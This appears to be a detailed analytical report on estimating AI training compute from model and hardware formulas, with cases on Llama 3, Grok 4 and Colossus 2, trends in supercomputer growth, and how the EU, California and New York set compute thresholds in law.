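*CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, derives the term for attention's work on pairs of tokens, which the rule also leaves out:

attention FLOP per token = 6 × text length × width × layers

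Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. This version counts only the pairs the model needs. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) counts all pairs, so its formula has a 12 in place of the 6.

Llama 3 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. For passages of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 4% to the compute estimated by the rule of six, or 8% if all pairs of tokens are counted. Meta later trained the model on passages of 131,072 tokens, for which attention adds 67% or 134%. These percentages are too high if a passage contains several documents and the developer stops tokens in one document from drawing on those in another, as Meta did.

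Other errors depend on the type of model. Looking up a token in the model's vocabulary table takes no multiplication, yet the table's entries count as parameters. They make up about 0.5% of the parameters in Llama 3 405B but 6.5% in the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out that convolutional image networks use the same parameters many times per image, so the rule can greatly underestimate their compute.

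Published totals may also follow different conventions. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, which halves the total. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) includes repeated forward passes, which raises the total by a third. Anyone comparing two models has to check that both totals leave out these repeated passes.

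### Checking both formulas on Llama 3

Meta published the inputs for both formulas. It pretrained its 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Training the model took 30.84 million H100-hours, according to Meta's model card, which is reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*.

| Method | Calculation | Training compute |
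|---|---|---|
| Model, rule of six | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Model, with attention | 2.65 trillion FLOP per token × 15.6 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hardware, all hours productive | 30.84 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 41% | 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hardware, 90% of hours productive | The same × 90% | 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Meta's total matches the rule of six, so it probably comes from that formula and is not independent evidence. The simple hardware estimate is 19% higher than Meta's total, and attention explains about half of that gap. Nvidia gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for one passage of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65 trillion FLOP per token, which is 9% more than the rule of six gives.

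Interruptions, which took less than 10% of the run's time, could explain the rest. If the 30.84 million hours include that time, and the 41% MFU describes only steady training, the hardware estimate falls to between 4.1 and 4.5 × 10²⁵. The model card gives only one total for the model, so the hours may also include some of the training after pretraining.

This agreement is weaker evidence for the hardware formula than it looks, because Meta had to count the model's operations to calculate its MFU, so both methods rest partly on the same count. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours would have had to guess the MFU. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical for large runs, and that range gives 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still a good estimate. For most leading models, outsiders don't know the chip-hours either.

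### Colossus 2 at full size

Epoch AI's late November estimate for Colossus 2 was 1,475,000 H100e. If the whole site trained one model for 90 days, the calculation would be:

1,475,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 2.92 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

2.92 × 10²¹ FLOP/s × 7.78 million seconds = 2.27 × 10²⁸ FLOP at peak speed

The training compute comes to 7.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 35% MFU, or 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 11%, the MFU reported for xAI in the spring.

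H100-equivalents measure 8-bit speed, so the 35% utilization must also be relative to the 8-bit peak. Utilization of 35% is high but possible, since Nvidia's 8-bit benchmark of Llama 3 reached 43%. A developer that trains in 16-bit and reaches 35% of the 16-bit peak would get half as much training compute, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A larger one may well exist, because developers have released several generations of models since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, mostly without saying how much computation they used. Parts of Epoch AI's summary of its findings, which names Grok 4, are also out of date, since it still lists New Carlisle as the largest data center.

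| A run the size of Grok 4 on Colossus 2 | At 35% MFU | At 11% MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the site for 90 days | 6% | 20% |
| H100e for 90 days | 93,000 | 295,000 |
| Time on the whole site | 6 days | 18 days |

The last row is only a calculation. Using the whole site for six days would probably require batches so large that much of the computation would be wasted.

Grok 4 may be a poor guide to the largest training runs today. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the record for training compute had grown at that rate since July 2025, it would now be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size would need about 60% of Colossus 2 for 90 days at 35% MFU.

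The model formula gives another reason to doubt that anyone would use all of Colossus 2 for a single pretraining run. To use 7.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a model with one trillion active parameters would need about 1,300 trillion tokens, 85 times as many as Llama 3 was trained on. A model with ten trillion active parameters would still need 130 trillion. A company might run short of good text before chips, unless it trained on the same text many times or moved much of the computation to reinforcement learning.

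### A more realistic range

SpaceX's leases seem to leave 24–62% of the site for its own teams and the US military, and in April SpaceX was training seven models there. So 10%, 25% and 60% are reasonable low, middle and high values for the share of the site that one training run uses.

Training runs typically last two to four months. The blogger alby13 (2026) relays Musk's statement that pretraining the largest of the seven models, with 10 trillion parameters, takes about two months. An MFU of 20% against the 8-bit peak is a sensible middle value, close to what DeepSeek achieved with V3.

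The three middle values give a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, one-seventh of the full-site figure at 35% MFU. The next table changes one value at a time.

| Unknown | Low, middle and high values | Training compute, low to high | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the site | 10%, 25%, 60% | 0.45–2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6 |
| MFU | 11%, 20%, 35% | 0.62–2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.2 |
| Length | 60, 90, 120 days | 0.76–1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 |

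If all three values are low, the estimate for the run is 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the estimate for Grok 4. If all three are high, it is 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 13 times the Grok 4 estimate. Either extreme is unlikely because all three values would have to be at the edge of their ranges. The share of the site used for the run accounts for about half of the spread on a logarithmic scale, and it is the hardest of the three to estimate from satellite images and data sheets.

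The site's capacity is also uncertain, and it grew during this period. Epoch AI listed it at 1,112,000 H100e in August, so a 90-day run that ended in late November might have started with a quarter less capacity than this calculation assumes.

### How Epoch AI estimated Grok 4

xAI did not publish Grok 4's parameters, tokens or chip-hours. Epoch AI started from what it knew about the training of Grok 3, the previous model, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled it up. This gave 246 million H100-hours. Epoch AI warns of "significant uncertainty" because xAI's public statements are often vague.

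Epoch AI also estimates that the training used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. It calculated both figures from the estimate of chip-hours, so neither is independent evidence for that estimate.

A total of 246 million H100-hours is feasible. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100e by mid-February 2025, and a system of that size could supply those hours in 51 days. That would have left xAI about three months before the July release. A run twice as long would also have fit, so this check rules out very little.

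Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the chip-hours gives 565 teraFLOP/s per chip, which is 57% of an H100's 16-bit peak or 29% of its 8-bit peak. Reaching 57% would be remarkably high for a run of this size, since Meta reached 41% with Llama 3, so the estimate is easier to believe if xAI did much of the training in 8-bit numbers. At 41% of the 16-bit peak, the same chip-hours would give 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

An older list by Epoch AI puts Grok 3's training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly as much as Grok 4's. But xAI's description of Grok 4 at its launch suggests a larger gap. It seemed to say that the two models had equal amounts of pretraining and that Grok 4 then had about as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. If xAI was measuring chip time, the increase in FLOP could still be small, because reinforcement learning does much less arithmetic per chip-hour. Otherwise the estimate for Grok 3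 is too high or the one for Grok 4 is too low.

The most precise of Epoch AI's three confidence labels allows an error of a factor of three in either direction, and the least precise allows a factor of 31. A factor of three would put Grok 4 between 1.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even the top of that range is only a fifth of what Colossus 2 could do in 90 days at 35% MFU, so Grok 4 would still have used far less compute than the full site could supply. The same error would matter much more when ranking Grok 4 against its rivals.

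For some models, Epoch AI has even less information. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from this Epoch AI estimated that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI has also estimated training compute from benchmark scores, by fitting a curve to models whose compute is known. When it tested this method on such models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Estimates based on benchmark scores can't be used to test whether more compute leads to better scores, because the method relies on that assumption.

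New disclosure rules have helped only a little. Maynard reports in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that xAI's first summary of training data under EU law put Grok 4.5 in the largest size band for text. Maynard notes that the bands often group very different models together. The model formula requires a number of tokens, but the largest band has no upper limit.

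### Working backward

The compute used in a known training run sets a minimum on the number of chips needed to finish it in a given time. Llama 3's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have taken at least 3,700 H100s running for 120 days at their full 16-bit speed, or half as many running for 240 days. Meta actually used up to 16,384, more than four times the 120-day minimum, and the calculation doesn't show how many other chips Meta had.

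The size of a system gives only an upper limit on a training run's compute. Meta's cluster had about 24,600 H100s, and Llama 3's pretraining took 30.84 million GPU-hours, which is 78 days at 16,384 chips. At full speed, the whole cluster could have done 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, but the pretraining used 23% of that. Someone who guessed the model FLOP utilization (MFU) correctly but assumed that Meta had used every chip would have overestimated the run's compute by about 80%.

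In 90 days, Colossus 2 could perform at most 2.27 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 8-bit numbers. No real run would come close to that, so 7.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP is a more useful maximum. Knowing a system's size can therefore rule out runs that are too large for it, but a very large system could have been used for a run of almost any size.

The maximum applies to the company only if it trains at one site. If it trains across several, as Google and OpenAI have done, the relevant system includes all the sites it can connect well enough to train together.

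Companies also have reasons to use far less training compute than their systems could supply. According to Epoch AI (2025), OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's computing capacity was growing quickly. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University describes a trade-off between pretraining, later training and serving customers, which had not favored pretraining in the year before the article.

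### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and reused models

The rule of six assumes that every token goes through one forward and one backward pass. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes the attempts, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. If the developer trains on every attempt once, the total is eight operations instead of six. If it discards half of the tokens, the total rises to ten for each token it trains on.

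Training may also involve other models. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) separately counts the operations of a reward model, which scores each attempt, and a critic, which predicts the outcome at every token. Both can differ in size from the model being trained, so no single parameter count covers the whole process.

The hardware formula has a different problem, because chips that write attempts run far below their peak speed. Suppose four-fifths of the chips write attempts, roughly as in Beam's case, the rest update the model, and the developer trains on every attempt once. The writing chips then outnumber the updating chips four to one but do only a quarter of the total arithmetic, so each runs at a twelfth of the speed of an updating chip. If the updating chips reach 24% MFU, the writing chips reach 2%, and the average is 6.4%. At that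 rate, the whole of Colossus 2 would do 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, less than a fifth of the estimate at 35% MFU.

Synthetic data makes it unclear where a training run begins. Generating 5 trillion tokens with Llama 3 405B would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to pretrain it. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that text would take 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so producing the data would take 17 times as much compute as training on it. Denain and Wu treat the generation of synthetic data as research that comes before the final training run, so their estimate for either model would not include it.

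Developers also build several models on the same pretrained base. Epoch AI includes the base in a model's total and records later fine-tuning separately. This works for describing one model, but adding up the totals of several models counts the base more than once. If a base took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and two released models each added 1 × 10²⁶, each model's total is 5 × 10²⁶. Those totals sum to 10²⁷, but the hardware did only 6 × 10²⁶. Someone who watched the supercomputer only in the months before the second release would have seen just 1 × 10²⁶ of that work. Legal thresholds need explicit rules about which compute counts, since the same model could fall above or below a limit depending on the rule.

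## What system size shows about the leading developers

The largest AI supercomputers grow so quickly that a size figure means little without a date. Published estimates of their doubling time range from seven to ten months, mainly because researchers measured different things over different periods.

### How fast the largest systems grow

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 systems that opened between 2019 and early 2025. To estimate growth, they kept only confirmed systems with reliable data and fitted a trend to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened. Among those 57, peak 16-bit speed grew 2.5-fold a year (90% confidence interval: 2.4 to 2.7).

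In June 2026, Epoch AI measured only the largest site at each date since August 2024 and found that the record for peak 8-bit speed grew 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarizes a similar study from September 2026, which found that the record for IT power grew more slowly. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the growth in the combined speed of all AI chips sold each quarter.

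| What grew | Sample | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed of leading systems | 57 systems | 2019 to early 2025 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| 8-bit speed of the largest site | About 10 records | August 2024 to mid-2026 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| IT power of the largest site | Successive records | Mid-2024 to September 2026 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Speed of all AI chips sold per quarter | Worldwide sales | 2024 to 2026 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

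Better chips explain why computing speed grew faster than power:

growth in speed = growth in power × growth in speed per watt

Speed at the record sites grew by a factor of 3.3 a year and power by a factor of 2.3, so speed per watt rose roughly 40% a year. Pilz and colleagues found a similar improvement of 34% a year in their older sample.

The gap between seven and nine months is harder to interpret. Part of it exists because Pilz and colleagues included government and university systems, which grew more slowly. Company systems alone grew 2.7-fold a year, doubling about every eight months. The number format also matters. H100s run faster with 8-bit numbers, but the V100s that dominated in 2019 did not, so a series that tracks 16-bit performance misses some of the improvement.

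The gap may also be partly noise. Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations that randomly varied the sites' sizes and dates within their likely errors. Most gave growth between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling time of five to ten months. That range includes the nine months that Pilz and colleagues found.

The way researchers find and choose systems affects both results. Pilz and colleagues relied largely on public announcements, so they captured only 10–20% of the world's capacity and few of Google's TPUs, though they found about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. The missing systems would distort the growth rate only if the share missed changed over time. Starting the series earlier would probably have given slower growth, because several systems from 2017 and 2018 were well above the later trend.

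Epoch AI started its series when the first large sites of the AI investment boom were opening, so the series measures growth during a boom. Taking the largest site at each date also favors overestimates. If three sites are about the same size, the one that analysts overestimated most is likely to be recorded as the largest.

The trend has held so far. Extending it to late November 2026 gives about 1.4 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.475 million for Colossus 2 at that time. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

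### A record that changes hands

The record passed from one site to another eight times in 22 months. The table combines Epoch AI's June series with its later record for Colossus 2.

| Date of record | Site | H100e | Owner | Main users at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | 80,000 | Google | Google |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | xAI | xAI |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | xAI | xAI |
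| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 | Meta | Meta |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | Meta | Meta |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | SpaceX | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |

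Some of these changes in the lead may not have happened. Prometheus took the lead in February 2026 by about 4%, but Epoch AI expects even its estimates for record sites to be off by more than a factor of 1.3 about a fifth of the time. Which site leads also depends on the measure. On November 6, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2 by IT power.

A large training run alone usually takes two to four months, so a company that has the largest AI supercomputer for only a few months has little time to use that lead to train a better model. A company's lead in any given month is therefore weak evidence that its next model will be the strongest.

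### Does a larger system lead to a better model?

A larger system allows a larger training run, and more training compute has generally produced more capable models. Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index. Google DeepMind attributed the result to more computing and organizational investment.

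This supports a link between computing and capability, though the company did not separate the two causes. It is weaker evidence that capability is linked to the size of any one site. Google has not held the record since 2024, and its capacity is unusually spread out. In late May 2026, Epoch AI's data included 13 working Google sites with a total of about 1.6 million H100e, and no site had more than about 310,000. A ranking by largest site would have put Google well behind Meta, even though those 13 sites together had twice the capacity of Prometheus.

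SpaceX seems to be the clearest case against a link between computing capacity and model quality. On November 10, 2026, it owned the largest known AI data center by computing capacity, but Musk said its unreleased Grok 4.8 model was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival...* (International Business Times UK, November 2026) also reported Musk's prediction that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

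The comparison looks different when it includes all the computing each developer can use. The next table compares Epoch AI's estimates of that total with the largest site each developer owns or mainly uses. Four of the site figures come from Epoch AI's latest ranking, and Google's comes from an earlier version.

| Developer | Largest site it owns or mainly uses | H100e at that site, autumn 2026 | All computing, end of 2025 (H100e) |
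|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 635,000 |
| OpenAI | Abilene | 1,019,000 | 1.74 million |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1.19 million |
| Meta | Prometheus | 770,000 | 1.00 million |
| Google DeepMind | Pryor | 637,000 | 1.58 million |

SpaceXAI ranks first by site size but last by total computing, while Google DeepMind ranks last by site size and second by total computing. The figures in the two columns are almost a year apart, and SpaceXAI has since grown a great deal. SpaceX also rents much of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, so the owner of the largest site supplies chips to the developer whose model Musk considered better. Grok 4.8 therefore shows that owning a large site is a poor guide to model quality, but it is little evidence of whether computing matters.

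Timing weakens the example further. Colossus 2 had only 556,000 H100e in April, so much of the training for a model ready in November may have taken place on a far smaller system. If Grok 5 was trained on the larger system, it will be a better test.

### Diminishing returns and scaling laws

Even a true difference in training compute may produce only a modest difference between models. Developers measure pretraining by loss, a number that falls as the model predicts unseen text better. Researchers found that loss falls in a fairly regular way as training compute grows, a pattern they call a scaling law. A common form is:

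loss = floor + constant ÷ (training compute)^α

The floor is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α is small. If it were 0.1, doubling the training compute would remove only about 7% of the loss above the floor. A developer with better data or a better training method could easily train a better model than a developer whose system is twice as large.

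The same formula predicts that loss will fall by less each year, even if training compute grows fivefold annually. If the loss above the floor starts at 1 and α is 0.1, it falls to 0.85 after one year, 0.72 after two and 0.62 after three.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports how well OpenAI's base models predicted the company's own code. METR, an independent evaluator, used this record to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, November 2026).

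More chips alone can't plausibly explain this. In the formula, the loss above the floor shrinks seven times as fast in percentage terms only if the yearly growth factor is raised to the seventh power. Fivefold growth would have to become 5⁷, or about 78,000-fold, whatever the value of α. This is rough because METR's figure is for the loss itself, and results on OpenAI's code may not carry over to other text. Still, the largest site's capacity has been growing only about 3.3-fold a year, so most of the acceleration must have come from something else.

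### Algorithmic progress and distillation

The likeliest source is algorithmic progress, which means improvements in model design, training data and training methods that let a model reach the same capability with less computation. Analysts sometimes combine the two effects:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A developer whose methods are three times as efficient as a rival's can use 500,000 H100e to match the rival's training run on 1.5 million, but a satellite image would show only the difference in hardware.

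Estimates of past training runs suggest how large the effect can be. *Power & grid demand*, an online page that reproduces Epoch AI data, gives about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced in December 2023. It gives about 6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which OpenAI released 20 months later and which was far more capable. GPT-4.5, released between the two, used about six times as much compute as GPT-5. Any of these estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, but even with errors that large, training compute would not predict the order of these models well.

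Computing remains important as algorithms improve, because developers need chips to test new methods. A company with a lot of research computing can try more ideas and may find better ones sooner. The size of one final run therefore becomes less informative, while the total computing available for research may still matter a great deal.

Distillation also makes a developer's system size less informative, because a "student" model trained on text written by a stronger "teacher" model benefits from computation that someone else paid for. In the earlier example of a small model trained on text written by Llama 3 405B, training the student takes less than 1% of the compute that Meta used to pretrain the teacher. If the student's developer bought the text from a company that ran Llama 3, the size of its own hardware would reflect neither the teacher's training nor the writing of the text.

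A student model usually remains weaker than its teacher in general ability, so distillation helps developers catch up more than it helps them take the lead. A developer with a small system might therefore stay fairly close to the leaders, even if it could not have trained a comparable model from scratch.

### China and the Horinger data center

Comparisons between countries raise the same problem. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

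The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings, but one zone has few cooling towers and probably contains no powerful AI chips. Cottier and Bye estimated that the cooling equipment on four buildings in the other two zones could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI then left out one building that had not opened and multiplied the remaining capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the area, to get about 170 MW.

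Cottier and Bye inferred the number of chips from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that chips start work four months after sale. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equal to about 0.76 H100s, and 8,000 of the older 910B chips. The total is 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

The 7% is this total as a share of the 1,112,000 H100e that Epoch AI then listed for Colossus 2. Horinger has about 5.5% of the late November figure of 1,475,000, or 2–10% across Horinger's confidence interval. The share fell because Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 and left its estimate for Horinger unchanged.

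The comparison is good evidence that one of Huawei's main sites is far smaller than the largest American one. It also fits what is known about chip production. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei's chip output provides about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia's.

But Horinger is not the upper limit for China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100e and projects that it will have 388,000 by late 2027. Epoch AI's June data put Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000, although Cottier and Bye did not name it among the sites likely to match Horinger. Tom's Hardware reported that Z.ai would train its GLM models at its new one-gigawatt site, which was then only partly switched on.

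The size of a Chinese site also doesn't show how much training happens there. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. This would be one of the largest known groups of Huawei chips, but DeepSeek intends to use them to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train on them. It trained V3 on Nvidia chips. Developers can also use systems in other countries through cloud services, so a system's location doesn't show who uses it, as Pilz and colleagues point out.

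Horinger is also large enough for a major training run. If all its chips worked on one model for 90 days at 20% of their 8-bit peak, they would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and about 75 times DeepSeek-V3's training compute. This calculation does not establish whether Huawei's network and software could sustain such a run.

The gap in hardware also appears to be wider than the gap in models. Horinger reached 81,000 H100e in August 2026, two years after Papillion held the world record with about the same capacity. But in October, Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the cybersecurity performance that the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. This comparison covers only cybersecurity, and Z.ai may not train at sites like Horinger. Still, the two-year hardware gap would have been a poor estimate of how far this model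 lagged.

### Which measures to combine

Single-site size is most useful for judging whether a developer could do a very large synchronized pretraining run. It can mislead because the owner may rent out the site, and a developer such as Google can combine several smaller ones. The total computing power available to a developer is a better guide to how many experiments, large runs and rounds of reinforcement learning it can do.

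Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. A list of data center owners would leave out most of Anthropic's growth, because Anthropic rents nearly all of its chips. Spending is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity, because prices vary between contracts.

Peak speed can also understate growth in the capacity to run models, which developers use for reinforcement learning as well as to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

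Model results measure what a developer achieved with its computing power. They arrive late because training and testing take months, and they don't show whether a good score came from more chips, better methods or distillation. They also cover only the models that a company chooses to release or describe.

The measures are most informative when they conflict. If a company owns a very large site but has weaker models, an analyst should check how much of the site it rents out, when the chips started working and how efficiently it trains. If a company has strong models but no large site, the analyst should look for rented capacity, training across several sites, better methods and distillation. For SpaceX, the leases explain part of the mismatch, and Grok 5 may show how much of the rest was due to timing.

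## How laws use computing thresholds

The EU, California and New York have each passed a law with a threshold for a model's training compute, measured in total operations. President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also had a threshold for hardware, measured in operations per second. A model threshold applies to anyone who trains a large enough model, whatever chips they use, while a hardware threshold applies to the owner of a large enough cluster, even if nobody has trained anything on it.

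### Thresholds for models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. These developers must assess and reduce their models' risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as amended in July 2026, still has that figure.

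The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. Companies allocate chips to a large run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the run's total computation before pretraining starts. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

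California's SB 53 has a threshold ten times as high, at more than 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Both states put most of the duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's original version used computing to decide which developers were large, but an amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

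| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| First report on a model | Notice to the Commission, often before training ends | Public report by the day of release | Public report by the day of release |
| Compute figure in that report | Required, to two significant figures | Not required | Not required |
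| Deadline for serious safety incidents | Set separately from the threshold rules | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Large developers must also register in New York by January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened. The law requires them to disclose names, addresses, owners and contacts but not training compute, although the state office can ask for more.

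By the estimates in earlier sections, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) is below both the EU and state thresholds. Llama 3 405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) is above the EU's but below the states', and Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) is above both.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Representative Jay Obernolte put forward in July, would also use the states' figure of 10²⁶ operations, combined with tests of revenue and AI spending. To count as "very large", for example, a developer would need more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

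### What the EU counts

The state definitions don't explain how to estimate training compute. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) are much more detailed. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

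| Activity | Must the developer count it? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including text the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Exploratory research and safety tests | No |
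| Repeating forward passes to save memory | No |

The attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning are a kind of private synthetic data, so developers apparently have to count the computation used to produce all of them, even the ones they discard.

The rules on synthetic data can determine whether a small model exceeds the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens generated by Llama 3 405B. The training takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating the text takes 1.2 × 10²⁵. If the text is private, the developer has to count both, which puts the model above the threshold. If the text is public, the developer counts only the training, so an identical model would be at 7% of the threshold.

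Developers can estimate the total with either the hardware formula or the model formula. The guidelines give the rule of six as an approximation of the model formula. If the number of chips changes during training, a developer using the hardware formula calculates each period separately and adds the results. Every operation counts equally, whatever the number format, so switching from 16 to 8 bits doesn't change a model's total.

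The estimate should, in the developer's "best judgement", be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and the developer must record its method and assumptions. For Llama 3, the two methods gave 3.8 and 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a difference well within that margin. The margin can matter near the threshold, because a model with an acceptable estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have a true total of 1.04 × 10²⁵.

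Using the wrong parameter count could cause a much larger error. The guidelines offer the rule of six for "some dense" language models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every token, and they define the parameter count as the total. Someone who applied this rule to DeepSeek-V3, which is not dense, would get 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the threshold. The correct figure is a third of the threshold.

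The hardware formula can cause a similar error because it uses average "GPU utilisation", which the guidelines don't define. A developer that took this figure from its monitoring tools could report almost four times the correct amount of compute, as in the earlier example of a chip with 95% GPU utilization and 25% MFU. MFU fits the guidelines best because both exclude repeated forward passes. The guidelines' examples assume 50% utilization, which is high for a real training run.

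### The cluster threshold of 2023

Biden's executive order required owners to report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. It covered machines in a single data center, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. It didn't specify a number format, and for the H100 the choice changes the result by a factor of two:

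16-bit: 10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) = about 101,000 H100s

8-bit: 10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) = about 51,000 H100s

Colossus 1 opened with 100,000 H100s in September 2024, while the order was in force. Its maximum speed was 1% below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and almost twice the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests that the 8-bit speed should count, but that reading effectively lowers the threshold with each new generation of chips.

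| Chip | GPUs needed at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 51,000 | Not supported |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 |

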